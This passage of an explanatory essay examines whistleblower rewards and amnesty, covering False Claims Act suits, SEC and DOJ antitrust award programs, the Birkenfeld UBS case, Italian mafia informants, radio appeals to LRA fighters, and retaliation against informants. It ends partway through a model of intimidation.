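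The Eleventh Circuit sent two other objections back to the district court. The Constitution gives the president executive power and the duty to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. Opponents argue that a private person who sues in the government's name exercises some of that power without enough presidential control. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions on FCA* (2026) reports that three Supreme Court justices have invited scrutiny of such arguments, and predicts that the arguments will reach the Supreme Court soon. The appeal over the $1.6 billion Janssen judgment also raises them, but the judges have referred that case to a mediator.

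The objections look strongest where the government has declined a case, since the relator then runs it largely alone. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) advises defendants, particularly in such cases, to preserve all three arguments. If the Supreme Court accepted them, Congress could presumably still pay informants for tips, as it does in the SEC program, but the accountant could no longer pursue a case that officials had declined. Even without such a ruling, she would risk having a court dismiss her case years after she gave up her job to bring it. Zafirov has been in court for seven years and still has no judgment.

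### From tip to SEC award

The accountant can't sue on the SEC's behalf, so if the agency does nothing with her tip, she has no case of her own to pursue. But she avoids the cost of a lawsuit. She can also stay anonymous if she acts through a lawyer, as Silver Law Group (2026) explains in announcing a client's award. The lawyer submits the tip and deals with the agency, and the accountant discloses her identity to the SEC only when it is ready to pay her.

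An SEC whistleblower's information must be original, meaning it comes from her own knowledge or analysis, and she must volunteer it before the agency asks her about the subject. If it helps the SEC win sanctions of more than $1 million, the agency posts a public notice of the case and she can apply for an award. Staff make a preliminary recommendation and the commissioners decide. An unsuccessful applicant can go to court. In May 2026 a federal appeals court ordered the SEC to reconsider a denial it had not adequately explained (Corso, 2026, *DC Circ. Says SEC Whistleblower Denial Doesn't Pass Muster*).

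If the SEC collected $40 million, its 10 to 30 percent range would give the accountant between $4 million and $12 million. In smaller cases, where the award could not exceed $5 million, the SEC presumes that an informant should get the full 30 percent unless she has done something that counts against her. A $10 million penalty would normally earn her $3 million. In larger cases, the SEC considers how important her information was and how much she helped. It also reduces awards for informants who waited too long to report, as it did with eight awards in fiscal 2025.

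A client of Silver Law Group received $19.95 million in June 2026 from a case with more than $75 million in sanctions, so the award was at most about 27 percent of the sanctions. The SEC had not known about the alleged misconduct, and the informant worked with investigators for years.

The SEC has no strict first-to-file rule. If the accountant and a colleague both send useful tips, they share a single award of up to 30 percent, which the agency divides based on the significance and timing of what each provided. The second person to report can therefore still earn money, which creates the same trade-off as the European Commission's leniency discounts.

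The SEC pays awards from a dedicated fund, which it fills with money from people and companies that broke securities law. The fund held $319 million at the end of fiscal 2025. Payment doesn't depend on an annual vote in Congress, and Aubert and colleagues thought such a fund would make large rewards more credible. But the informant still bears the risk that the wrongdoer can't pay. In 2025, the SEC granted an award to an informant who had saved its staff a great deal of time, but the informant received nothing because the SEC hadn't collected any money in the case.

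### A sharp fall in awards, then a recovery

SEC awards vary widely from year to year. Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026) describes a notable decline in fiscal 2025 from the $255 million awarded the year before. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reported that the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first three months of fiscal 2026. Whistleblower advocates saw signs of an unprecedented reluctance to pay.

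Awards resumed in March 2026, and a single award in April exceeded $50 million, according to Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding And Why Now Is The Time* (2026). Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) puts the total for the year at more than $158 million and also gives the enforcement figures in the table.

| Fiscal year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards | $255 million | $60 million | $158 million |
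| People who received one | 47 | 48 | 65 |
| Tips | About 25,000 | About 27,000 | About 26,000 |
| Enforcement actions | 583 | 456 | 348 |
| Money the SEC obtained orders for | $8.2 billion | $17.9 billion | $1.1 billion |

The early denials now look more like a result of chance timing than a change of policy. There are only a few dozen recipients a year, so one large case can change the total substantially. The April award alone made up about a third of it.

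The last row of the table is more worrying for future informants, because awards usually come years after a tip and the recent ones mostly reflect older cases. The SEC (2026) reports that it obtained orders for only $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, of which a court treated $235 million as already satisfied in a separate case. Even if every remaining dollar came from an informant's tip and the agency collected it all, a 30 percent share would be $258 million. Actual awards from those cases will be much lower, because many cases begin without a tip.

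An average tip is worth very little. Awards in fiscal 2025 came to about $4,000 per tip, even after excluding the roughly 12,000 of 27,000 tips that two people submitted. The accountant can expect far better odds because she has documents, and most people who send tips do not. But she can't be confident of an award even if the SEC wins a case on the subject, because the agency rewarded 48 people that year and turned down 275.

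### Whether money brings people forward

The number of tips and lawsuits can't show how many informants would have come forward without a reward. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) approached this problem by comparing industries. They collected 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, starting mainly from shareholder lawsuits, and identified who first exposed each one.

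No single group dominated. Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds, auditors 10 percent and the SEC only 7 percent. Journalists, industry regulators, financial analysts and others exposed the rest. But employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where they could often sue under the False Claims Act because the government pays so many of the bills. They exposed 14 percent in industries where such suits were generally unavailable.

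The gap suggests that money matters a great deal, although part of the gap may have another cause. A billing clerk can spot a false invoice more easily than a factory worker can spot a false profit forecast, so health care employees might expose more fraud even without a reward. The sample also includes only discovered frauds. If rewards helped expose health care frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, the sample would include those cases but miss similar ones in other industries.

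*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Perez-Cavazos, 2021) examines how relators and the government behave under the False Claims Act when the financial incentives are stronger, rather than comparing industries. With stronger incentives, relators filed more suits, and the government investigated them for longer and joined a larger percentage of them. A larger percentage also ended in a settlement.

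The two percentages are more informative than the number of suits. Suppose relators normally file 100 suits and the government joins 25. If a larger reward attracted 50 more suits, all hopeless, the government would still join 25, and its rate would fall from 25 to 17 percent. A rising rate means the extra suits were on average at least as strong as the old ones, unless the government had become less selective. This is good evidence that larger rewards bring out real information, at least within the range that relators have been offered.

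In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) matched government records of employees' complaints with American enforcement cases over false financial reporting. Where an employee had blown the whistle, penalties were about $90 million higher for firms and more than $50 million higher for the individuals responsible, and executives' prison sentences were around two years longer. Officials also began proceedings sooner.

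Employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would bring heavier penalties anyway. Call and colleagues adjusted for the severity of the misconduct as far as their data allowed, but some difference in severity may remain. The complaints they studied came from employees who said their employers had retaliated against them, and probably relatively few of them hoped for a reward. The study is therefore about how much inside information helps prosecutors, and provides little evidence on whether paying for it produces more.

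### Whether rewards prevent fraud

Medicare is one of the few places where researchers can estimate how much fraud a reward prevents, because the program records every bill it receives. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis examined several successful whistleblower cases about particular kinds of overbilling. He compared Medicare's spending on the treatments at issue with that on similar treatments not involved in a lawsuit. If spending on a treatment fell after the case while spending on the similar treatments continued as before, he attributed the drop to deterrence.

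The cases produced $1.9 billion in settlements, but Leder-Luis estimates that the resulting change in billing saved Medicare nearly $19 billion. Other hospitals and doctors apparently saw the cases and stopped billing in the same way. Even if every relator had received 25 percent of the settlement, the rewards would have totaled $475 million, or about 2.5 percent of the savings.

He chose successful cases about widespread practices, so his results don't show that every dollar recovered under the act saves another ten. Some savings may also have come from changes in Medicare's rules. One of the cases involved extra payments that hospitals receive for unusually expensive patients, and Medicare tightened the formula for those payments in 2003, after the abuses came to light. An informant can claim some credit when officials close a loophole because of what she exposed, but those savings don't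 come from fear of the next informant.

Berger and Lee (2022) looked for a similar effect from the SEC program in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* The program began everywhere in the United States at once, so they couldn't compare states with and without it. But some states already had their own false claims acts. If one of those states' pension funds owned shares in a company, that company could already face a whistleblower suit for deceiving investors, so the SEC program changed less for it than for other companies. Berger and Lee found that the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12 to 22 percent at the newly exposed companies, relative to those already exposed.

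Accounting fraud is much harder to observe than a Medicare bill, so researchers have to rely on enforcement cases or on statistical warning signs in company accounts, and either can miss a well-hidden fraud. The Dodd-Frank Act also changed many other rules in 2010, and the comparison is sound only if those changes affected both groups equally. Still, the result fits an earlier study, Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (2017), which found that companies were less likely to misreport their finances for at least two years after an employee accused them of wrongdoing.

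Together, these studies make a stronger case for deterrence than the field evidence on leniency does. Leder-Luis could observe the bills directly, while cartel researchers have had to infer the number of hidden cartels from those that authorities caught.

### Paying for information about cartels

Competition authorities have been more cautious about paying informants. South Korea has paid them since the early 2000s and now offers up to 3 billion won, or about $2 million. Britain began offering up to £100,000 in 2008 and raised the limit to £250,000 in 2023. For a cartel fined the equivalent of $40 million, the Korean maximum would be about 5 percent of the fine and the British maximum less than 1 percent.

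The United States now offers much more. The Justice Department and the Postal Service signed an agreement in May 2025 and announced a reward program that July. It pays 15 to 30 percent of a criminal fine of more than $1 million, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026). If the accountant's employer were fined $40 million, she could receive $6 million to $12 million.

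The Postal Service is involved because the program relies on its legal authority to pay rewards. The offence therefore has to affect the Postal Service in some way, but the first case suggests that this requirement is easy to meet.

That case concerned EBLOCK, which runs online auctions of used cars. EBLOCK bought a rival auction platform in November 2020, and prosecutors alleged that employees of the acquired business were rigging bids with another company. They shared confidential bidding information, agreed on the most they would pay for certain cars, and divided the profits. The platform also carried fake bids intended to push up prices. EBLOCK failed to stop the scheme, which continued until February 2022. The company paid a $3.28 million fine under an agreement that deferred its prosecution.

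On January 29, 2026, the government paid the informant $1 million, roughly the 30 percent maximum. The conspirators had sent documents through the mail, though the Postal Service was not a direct victim. Danks, Mueller and colleagues (2026) conclude in *DOJ Antitrust Division Announces First-Ever Whistleblower Payment* that the program could reach almost every part of the American economy.

The program may also strengthen the race to report. The cement maker's lawyer who found the secret sales reports used to worry only that the other firm would confess first. Now her own firm's accountant, or anyone at the other firm who knows, might report before she does. Her firm could then no longer be the first to tell the department about the cartel, and it might lose its chance of automatic immunity. Danks and colleagues expect more companies to seek leniency as a result. A Justice Department official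 has said that the "race is faster now" and that the offer had brought in a "frenzy" of reports. But officials have an interest in making the race sound fast, as they do with leniency.

Aubert and colleagues' theory suggests that the American rewards are large enough to break cartels. In the earlier example with three informed managers at each cement maker, a bounty of about $200,000 per manager was enough if the firm could also get immunity. Fifteen percent of that cartel's $60 million fine would be $9 million. If cartels survive such offers, the reason will probably be something the example left out, such as doubt that the government will pay, years of waiting, or fear of what colleagues will do. It is too soon to tell whether they will survive, since most cartel investigations take longer than the program has existed.

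The accountant's reward also depends on somebody paying a criminal fine. If her report prompts her employer to confess and it still qualifies for immunity, her reward would have to come from the fines of the other cartel members. In a two-firm cartel, she would receive nothing unless the other company was convicted and able to pay.

### How many informants were conspirators

Few of the studies separate informants who took part in the fraud from those who only saw it. In Dyck, Morse and Zingales' sample, the journalists, regulators and analysts were outsiders, but an employee could be a participant or a bystander. A nurse who notices false diagnosis codes is a bystander, but a clerk who has been entering them on her manager's orders has taken part, perhaps without fully understanding what she was doing. A researcher who counts both as employees can't tell which of them responded to money.

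The best available figure comes from the SEC, which reduced four awards in fiscal 2025 because the informant had participated in the misconduct or profited from it. It made awards to 48 people that year, so if each reduction concerned one person, participants were about one in twelve of the recipients. The proportion among people with useful information could be higher, because the SEC program offers money without immunity from prosecution, which gives guilty informants a reason to stay away. The government has not identified the EBLOCK informant or said publicly whether that person took part in the bid rigging.

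The evidence therefore supports paying bystanders much more clearly than paying conspirators. Like the cement maker, a bystander weighs a gain against what she would lose by speaking. But she has no share of the illegal profit to give up and no punishment of her own to fear, and she may owe the conspirators no loyalty.

Bystanders can make a conspiracy unstable by raising the chance of detection, even if no member is tempted by a reward. In the earlier example of two cement makers, the yearly chance of detection was 10 percent, and immunity alone would break the cartel if that chance rose above about 10.8 percent. An accountant with a 1 percent chance each year of successfully reporting the cartel would raise it to 10.9 percent. Without a leniency program, the chance of detection would have to reach 13 percent, so her chance of successfully reporting would have to be about 3.3 percent. The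 example starts close to the breaking point, and a more profitable cartel would survive a much higher chance of detection.

Conspirators can limit this risk by letting fewer people find out. They can keep sales reports away from the accountants, or meet in person and write nothing down. These precautions make it harder for the members to monitor each other, but they leave fewer bystanders who could report the conspiracy for a reward. If the precautions go far enough, only the members know enough to claim one.

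## Deals with people who took part

Even if a cartel hides its sales reports from the accountants, the sales manager who writes them can name everyone who came to the meetings, explain the abbreviations in the notes and perhaps record the next phone call. But he also helped overcharge the firm's customers for years, so to get his evidence the government has to excuse his part in the cartel, pay him, or both.

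Many people find deals with participants unjust. A manager who knows he can later trade evidence for his freedom also has less reason to refuse when his boss asks him to join the scheme. But a government that deals only with innocent informants may get no evidence.

### Immunity, a shorter sentence and a reward

Besides immunity or a reward, the sales manager might get a reduced sentence, which would leave him with a criminal record but less time in prison. In the United States, prosecutors decide whether to charge him, a judge decides his sentence, and a court or an agency such as the SEC decides on any reward. A favorable decision from one doesn't bind the others. If he pleads guilty to get a shorter sentence, the conviction can disqualify him from the reward.

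Suppose a participant in a conspiracy would pay $10 million to avoid a conviction. If he keeps quiet, he still has a 10 percent chance of being convicted, an expected cost of $1 million. If he reports without protection, his own evidence raises the chance to 50 percent and the expected cost to $5 million. A reward would have to make up the $4 million difference. But if a conviction cancels the reward, he would collect it only half the time, so it would have to exceed $8 million. With immunity, he should report even without a reward, because he would avoid the $1 million he expects to lose by staying quiet.

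American reward programs offer a participant in the wrongdoing money but not immunity. Under the False Claims Act, if a relator (the whistleblower who brings the suit) planned and initiated the fraud, the court can reduce his share by as much as it thinks appropriate. A relator convicted of a crime arising from his role in the fraud must leave the suit and gets nothing, although the government can continue without him. A clerk who entered false billing codes on her manager's orders did not plan the fraud, so she can expect a normal share unless she is convicted.

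The SEC can also pay participants. But under the *No amnesty* rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, it can still bring a case against an informant over his own conduct, and promises only to consider his cooperation. It can't protect him from criminal prosecution, and the Dodd-Frank Act bars awards to anyone convicted of a related crime. Under another rule, *Awards to whistleblowers who engage in culpable conduct*, the SEC calculates his award without counting penalties he pays himself or those paid by a company whose liability rests substantially on conduct he directed, planned or initiated. So if the fraud was his idea, his employer's $40 million penalty doesn't count and he gets nothing. If he only helped carry it out, he can seek the usual share, which the SEC may reduce for his part in it.

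Antitrust leniency offers individuals immunity but no money. The immunity matters to the sales manager because price fixing can bring up to ten years in prison. He can apply without his employer if the Justice Department has not yet heard about the cartel from anyone else. He must cooperate fully, as a firm must, and he can't have led the cartel or coerced others into it. His employer's immunity could cover him, but the other cement maker's would not, so he has good reason to see a lawyer if his own firm is hesitating to apply.

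For most other white-collar crime, prosecutors used to decide such cases individually. In April 2024 they published terms in the Department of Justice's *The Criminal Division’s Pilot Program on Voluntary Self-Disclosures for Individuals*. People who meet its conditions receive a non-prosecution agreement, a written promise not to bring charges. Mondaq's *DOJ Dangles More Carrots for Individual Informants with New Pilot Program* describes the pilot as meant to fill the gap left by a planned cash-reward program for informants who had not taken part in the crime. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan had started a similar program two months earlier, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Criminal Division Initiates Self-Disclosure Pilot Program for Individuals*.

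The pilot covers misconduct by banks, fraud in financial markets, bribery, health care fraud and fraud in federal contracts, in several cases only at companies with at least 50 employees. The informant has to:

- report something the department did not know, before any government investigation or inquiry
- describe his own role completely
- help to prosecute people or companies at least as guilty as he is
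- give up his profits and compensate victims

Chief executives, chief financial officers, organizers of the scheme and government officials can't qualify. Neither can people with a previous felony or fraud conviction or people whose crimes involved violence or threats.

The promise offers more certainty than a prosecutor's usual discretion, but the department describes the memorandum as internal guidance that creates no enforceable rights. The Criminal Division also needs approval from other parts of the department for offences they control, such as tax crimes. The pilot covers the sales manager's false certificate for the federal dam project, but the Antitrust Division handles price fixing, so he might need two agreements to be protected for both offences.

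In January 2026, the department's web page still described the pilot as operating. The Criminal Division planned to collect anonymized statistics on disclosures before deciding whether to extend, change or end the pilot. Those statistics would help show whether guilty employees trust the offer.

| US scheme | Protection from prosecution | Money | Participants who can't qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
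| False Claims Act | None | Share of the recovery, which a court can reduce for a planner | Anyone convicted over their role |
| SEC program | None | Share of the sanctions, excluding those tied to the informant's own plans | Anyone convicted of a related crime |
| Antitrust leniency for individuals | Immunity | None | Leaders and anyone who coerced others |
| 2024 pilot | Non-prosecution agreement | None | Organizers, top executives, officials and people with certain criminal records |

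### Prison and $104 million

The US government both imprisoned and rewarded Bradley Birkenfeld, an American who worked as a private banker for the Swiss bank UBS. In 2007 he told the Justice Department, the Senate, the SEC and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, how UBS helped rich Americans evade tax. Its bankers visited the United States to find clients and managed $20 billion of their assets, according to Bloomberg's *UBS Whistleblower Secures $104 Million IRS Award*. Birkenfeld pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison in 2009. He entered prison in January 2010 and left on August 1, 2012. Six weeks later his lawyers announced that the IRS had awarded him $104 million.

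Birkenfeld's evidence was valuable. UBS paid $780 million to avoid prosecution and agreed to name 4,450 American clients, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IRS awards UBS whistleblower Bradley Birkenfeld $104 million* (2012). Corporate Crime Reporter's *Birkenfeld’s $104 Million IRS Bounty* reports that the IRS said he had supplied information on taxpayers' behavior that it "had been unable to detect".

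Prosecutors had a different complaint, that he had exposed his employer while protecting one of his own clients. According to the tax lawyer Wood, they charged him with withholding information about his dealings with that client, a wealthy California developer. If prosecutors overlook such omissions, later informants will learn that they can confess selectively and still go free.

Birkenfeld's lawyers called the prosecution ill-conceived and accused the Justice Department of ignoring the whistleblower laws, according to emptywheel's *Bittersweet Justice for Bradley Birkenfeld*. ABA Journal's *Ex-Banker Birkenfeld Gets $104M for UBS Case Cooperation* reports that other observers thought the long sentence would discourage people from coming forward. The award may have undone some of the damage, but for more than two years a banker with similar secrets could see Birkenfeld in prison and could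 not know that he would receive an award.

The criticisms of Birkenfeld's candor and of his treatment can both be right, because prosecutors can insist on full disclosure and still agree in advance on what an informant will get for it. Birkenfeld had no such agreement when he first talked. The 2024 pilot might not have helped him, since his was a tax case and, according to prosecutors, he had not fully described his own role.

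Birkenfeld was also fortunate that his award came from the IRS. The IRS must refuse an award to someone convicted for planning and initiating a tax scheme, but he had joined one that the bank was already running. The law firm Morvillo Abramowitz (2012) asked whether he would have been paid under Dodd-Frank. He would probably have received nothing from the SEC, because that act excludes anyone convicted of a related crime. The False Claims Act has a similar bar.

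The IRS offered the bank's clients a simpler deal through an amnesty program, in which several thousand Americans voluntarily disclosed their foreign accounts. UBS was handing over thousands of names, so each client had to consider whether his own was among them. Unlike cartel immunity, the amnesty was not limited to the first person to confess, but clients had much the same fear as cartel members that somebody else would expose them.

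### Italy's accomplice witnesses

Italy has dealt with participants on a much larger scale. By the time it made membership of a mafia a crime in 1982, prosecutors had long struggled to prove what mafia bosses did, because bosses order crimes that others commit. Two trials of suspected Sicilian mafiosi in the late 1960s had 178 defendants and ended in ten convictions. At the second, prosecutors had no informants from inside the mafia, and few outsiders would risk their lives to testify.

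In the 1980s, Tommaso Buscetta became the first important mafioso to cooperate. He described to the judge Giovanni Falcone the commission through which leading members of the Sicilian mafia made decisions and settled disputes. His account allowed Falcone to hold the leaders responsible for crimes that others had committed on the organization's behalf. At the Palermo "maxi trial", which ended in 1987, the court convicted 360 of 474 defendants. Buscetta went to live in the United States under a new name.

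Few mafiosi followed his example until 1991, when the Italian government issued two decrees. The first, in January, protected people whose evidence put them in danger. The second, in May, offered partial or full amnesty to members who helped prosecutors and increased the punishment for those who did not. More than a thousand mafiosi have since cooperated.

Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues (2014), in *Accomplice Witnesses and Organized Crime*, examined whether the law worked. They measured deterrence by counting murders because almost all murders come to light, unlike cartels. In the paper's 2013 version, mafia murders rose to 719 in 1991 and fell 83 percent to 119 in 2007. There was about one mafia murder for every two other intentional murders in 1991, and one for every five by 2007.

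Acconcia and colleagues argue that the end of a single gang war cannot explain the decline in murders after 1991, because mafia wars take place within regional groups and murders peaked and then declined in four provinces with different mafias. A general decline in crime does not explain it either, because robberies and kidnappings unrelated to the mafia did not fall after 1991.

The comparison still can't isolate the effect of amnesty. Governments tend to pass emergency laws when violence is at its worst, and violence often subsides from a peak anyway. The same decree also raised penalties, and in 1992, after the mafia murdered Falcone and his colleague Paolo Borsellino, Italy imposed much harsher prison conditions on mafia bosses. A mafia may also become more discreet and commit fewer murders without selling fewer drugs or extorting fewer shopkeepers.

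The study also compares prosecutions of mafia groups with those of ordinary criminal gangs, whose members could not claim the new amnesty. It measures how many cases prosecutors opened for each crime the police reported. Informants talk to prosecutors instead of the police, so their evidence should raise this ratio. In the four regions where mafias are strongest, the ratio rose by 0.116 a year for mafia cases between 1993 and 2005, compared with 0.029 for ordinary gangs. The difference is consistent with informants leading prosecutors to new cases, but the regional data begin two years after the reform, and extra resources for fighting the mafia could have had a similar effect.

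Mafiosi rarely cooperated before they were under investigation, and they were less likely to cooperate when they had a better chance of acquittal. In the ten judicial districts most affected by mafias, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of defendants acquitted was associated with roughly one fewer new informant per district each year. Across 17 districts, the relationship was weaker and could have been due to chance. A member who expects to win his trial gains little from a deal, just as the cement makers had little reason to confess when they thought the investigation would fail.

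### How much amnesty, and how much protection

In the Italian study's model, amnesty can help a criminal organization. A boss has to pay his soldiers enough to make up for the punishment they risk. If a soldier faces a 50 percent chance of a 20-year sentence, the boss must compensate him for ten expected years in prison. If anyone who talks gets half the sentence, a soldier who plans to talk expects only five years. Soldiers then cost less to hire, but the boss runs a greater risk that one will testify against him. The best amnesty balances these two effects.

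With two soldiers, a smaller amnesty may be enough, because each worries that the other will talk. But the authorities should offer more if the two testimonies together would be far more convincing than either alone, because they then want both soldiers to talk. A strict first-reporter rule would discourage the second from doing so.

Protecting an informant can substitute for part of his amnesty. In the model, the state has to increase the sentence reduction by enough to offset the harm he expects from his former associates. Suppose he would otherwise serve 20 years and considers the danger of revenge as bad as another five. The state then has to take an extra five years off his sentence, unless it can remove the danger by giving him a new identity. If the danger is great enough, even full amnesty won't persuade him to inform, and the state has to add a reward.

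The Italian data can't show how much protection contributed, because both decrees came in the same year and applied to many of the same people. But without protection, mafiosi who accepted an amnesty would have exchanged a prison term for a serious risk of death, and it seems unlikely that a thousand of them would have done so.

### Kinship, belief and fear

Some members turn down deals that look overwhelmingly favorable. The Sicilian bosses Totò Riina and Bernardo Provenzano faced several life sentences and never cooperated. They and other leaders claimed to be protecting their status as "men of honor". For people who value that status most, a shorter sentence does not make up for losing it by informing.

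Family ties can have the same effect, since a man who informs on his brother may suffer from his brother's conviction. The 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria, recruits largely among blood relatives. Only 101 of the 833 informants in the Italian protection program in 2008 had given evidence about it, and Acconcia and colleagues attribute the low figure to family loyalty. Their own data partly undermine this explanation, because between 1995 and 2005 the program contained about 27 'Ndrangheta informants for every 100 people prosecuted as members, compared with 25 for the Sicilian mafia and 20 for the Camorra of Naples. The 'Ndrangheta may have had few informants because fewer of its members were prosecuted. But family loyalty may also have kept prosecutions low, which would raise the ratio of informants to prosecuted members.

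Armed groups show how amnesty works on members who stay because of belief or fear. The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), which Joseph Kony founded in northern Uganda in 1988, combined religious indoctrination with extreme violence. It abducted many of its fighters as children and forced some to kill relatives or friends. Fighters suspected of disloyalty could expect to be killed, and those who escaped could not be sure their villages would take them back.

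Uganda offered the fighters a blanket amnesty in 2000, but many did not believe it. Radio stations therefore began broadcasting appeals from parents and former fighters, along with directions for surrendering safely. One presenter told Invisible Children, an American charity that supported the broadcasts, that his task was to assure fighters that "whoever comes out will not be indicted". Hearing someone they had known in the bush speak as a free man gave fighters better evidence that the amnesty was real than the text of the law did.

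Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020), in *The Reach of Radio*, measured the effect of these broadcasts in four countries between 2008 and 2015. Stations are not placed at random, so simply comparing places with and without radio could mislead. The study instead used differences in reception caused by hills. Two places equally far from an antenna may receive very different signals because a ridge blocks one of them, and the ridge has nothing to do with how the war is going. The researchers divided the region into squares about 14 kilometers wide and compared how violence and defections changed in each as reception changed.

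*Rebel radio* (American Economic Association, 2020) attributes 297 of the 2,073 recorded returns and about 1,151 fewer deaths to the broadcasts. The 2018 working paper version estimated 520 returns and at least 2,222 deaths avoided. Because the estimates fell by about half between versions, the totals are much less certain than the finding that radio helped.

The working paper also found that most of the extra defections involved one or two people at a time, with no sign that one departure set off others. This differs from a cartel's race to report, as one would expect, since the amnesty was open to everyone and not only to the first to leave. Fighters did share the information, though. In a survey of former fighters in the Democratic Republic of Congo, about two thirds had heard the messages on the radio themselves, and 94 percent had heard other members discussing them.

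The broadcasts reduced deaths more when the world price of cotton was high, perhaps because returning fighters could then earn more from farming. But as the group shrank, the fighters who stayed looted more, especially food. A program that draws members away can therefore make those who stay more dangerous to people nearby in some ways.

Fighters could also qualify for the amnesty by giving up violence, without informing on the LRA, whereas applicants to a leniency program must provide evidence against the other members. Some fighters did more than leave. In *Demobilization as Defection, and Other Thoughts on Blurring Categories in Conflict*, Ross discusses a report that Kony's former bodyguards were helping American troops hunt him. The radio study doesn't measure how many defectors provided intelligence, so its results bear more on getting people to leave a violent group than on getting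 them to testify.

Military pressure does not appear to explain the link between the broadcasts and the defections. The armies of Uganda, Congo and South Sudan attacked the LRA's camps with American support in 2008 and scattered its forces, about two years before the main expansion of the broadcasts. But soldiers had no reason to concentrate their attacks in places where the hills let a radio signal through. Armand and colleagues found that their estimates barely changed when they took local military activity into account, and that government forces started fewer violent incidents where the broadcasts were more intense. In 250 simulations with randomly placed antennas, the simulated broadcasts had no effect on average.

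These checks make it unlikely that local military action explains the difference between places with good and bad reception. They don't show how many fighters would have left if no army had been pursuing the group. An Invisible Children employee quoted in Ross's *Can Radios Stop the Lord's Resistance Army in Congo?* said defections hardly occur when the LRA is not under much threat. If that is right, the broadcasts worked by showing frightened people a way out, and would have achieved much less with fighters who felt safe.

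## Retaliation and false reports

LRA fighters who believed in the amnesty still had to get past commanders who killed deserters. The accountant at the cement firm faces less danger, but she too has to consider how the people she exposes could retaliate. The authority has to decide whether to believe her, because an offer of money or immunity also attracts people who make false reports.

### What whistleblowers lose

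In Dyck, Morse and Zingales' sample of corporate frauds, 82 percent of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names said that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Rothschild and Miethe's 1999 study *Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation* found that about two thirds of the whistleblowers they surveyed had lost their jobs or retired under pressure, and a similar share said that employers in their field had blacklisted them.

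Both samples probably lean toward bad outcomes, because researchers seldom hear about an employee whose boss thanks her and fixes the problem. Surveys of ordinary employees avoid this bias, but respondents decide for themselves what counts as retaliation. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's American surveys, the share of people reporting misconduct who said they had faced retaliation rose from 44 percent in 2017 to 79 percent in 2020, though employers' behavior is unlikely to have changed that much in three years.

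A reward does not always make up for the damage a whistleblower suffers. For a 2010 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello interviewed 26 relators whose cases against drug companies had succeeded. The median award was about $3 million, yet most of the relators thought their awards were small compared with the years they had spent and the harm to their careers.

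Suppose reporting would cost the accountant $50,000 a year in lost income for ten years, and she has a one in ten chance of an award. The award would have to exceed $5 million to make reporting worthwhile, even if it came immediately. If the law halved her losses, an award above $2.5 million would be enough.

There is some evidence that reducing these losses brings people forward. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that employees complained more about workplace safety in American states that had raised unemployment benefits, which lower the cost of losing a job.

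American law also protects informants directly, but the protection has gaps. Since 2020, employees who report a cartel have been able to sue for reinstatement and lost pay, unless they planned and initiated the offence. Courts cannot make other firms in the industry hire them, though. The Dodd-Frank Act offers double back pay, but the Supreme Court held in 2018 that it covers only people who have reported to the SEC. If the accountant raises her concerns with her boss first and he fires her, she has to rely on less generous laws.

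### Immunity when the other side can hit back

In India, officials sometimes demand bribes for things citizens are already entitled to, such as a licence. In 2011, the economist Kaushik Basu proposed that the law should punish only the official, not the citizen who paid. The citizen could then report the bribe safely, and an official who expected this would be less likely to ask for one.

*Letting the briber go free* (Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2014) tested the proposal with students who played officials and citizens. According to ISBInsight, the research magazine of the Indian School of Business, 38 percent of officials demanded a bribe and 25 percent of citizens reported the demand when both sides were liable. When citizens had immunity, 24 percent of officials demanded a bribe and 59 percent of citizens reported it. If those reporting rates apply to the citizens who faced a demand,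 the share of encounters with an unreported demand fell from about 28 percent to about 10 percent.

Immunity worked less well when officials could retaliate or when citizens had little to gain by reporting. Abbink and colleagues conclude that it may not work well on its own outside the laboratory. Immunity removes only the state's penalty, and a citizen who needs another licence next year still has to deal with the same official or his friends.

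### Why an authority should not act on every report

One obvious way to protect the accountant is to keep her report confidential. But if inspectors visit only when someone has complained, and she is the only person who could have, their arrival gives her away. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, modelled this problem. It involves an authority, a possible wrongdoer and a witness who can't prove what she saw. With a manager as the wrongdoer and the accountant as the witness, events unfold as follows:

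1. The authority decides how likely it is to inspect after a complaint, and how likely after silence.
2. The manager decides whether to commit fraud. He also tells the accountant what he will do to her if inspectors come.
3. The accountant sees whether he has committed fraud, then complains or stays silent. The manager does not learn which.
4. Inspectors come or stay away. If they come, the manager carries out his threat.

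Suppose the fraud would earn the manager $35,000, and an inspection would cost him $100,000 if he is guilty. Complaining is worth $40,000 to the accountant, through a reward or a clear conscience. Every dollar of harm the manager does to her also costs him a dollar, because he loses a good employee and risks a lawsuit.

If the authority inspects after every complaint and never otherwise, he can silence her by threatening slightly more than $40,000 of harm. Because she stays silent, no inspectors come and he never has to carry out the threat, so intimidation costs him nothing and he keeps his $35,000.

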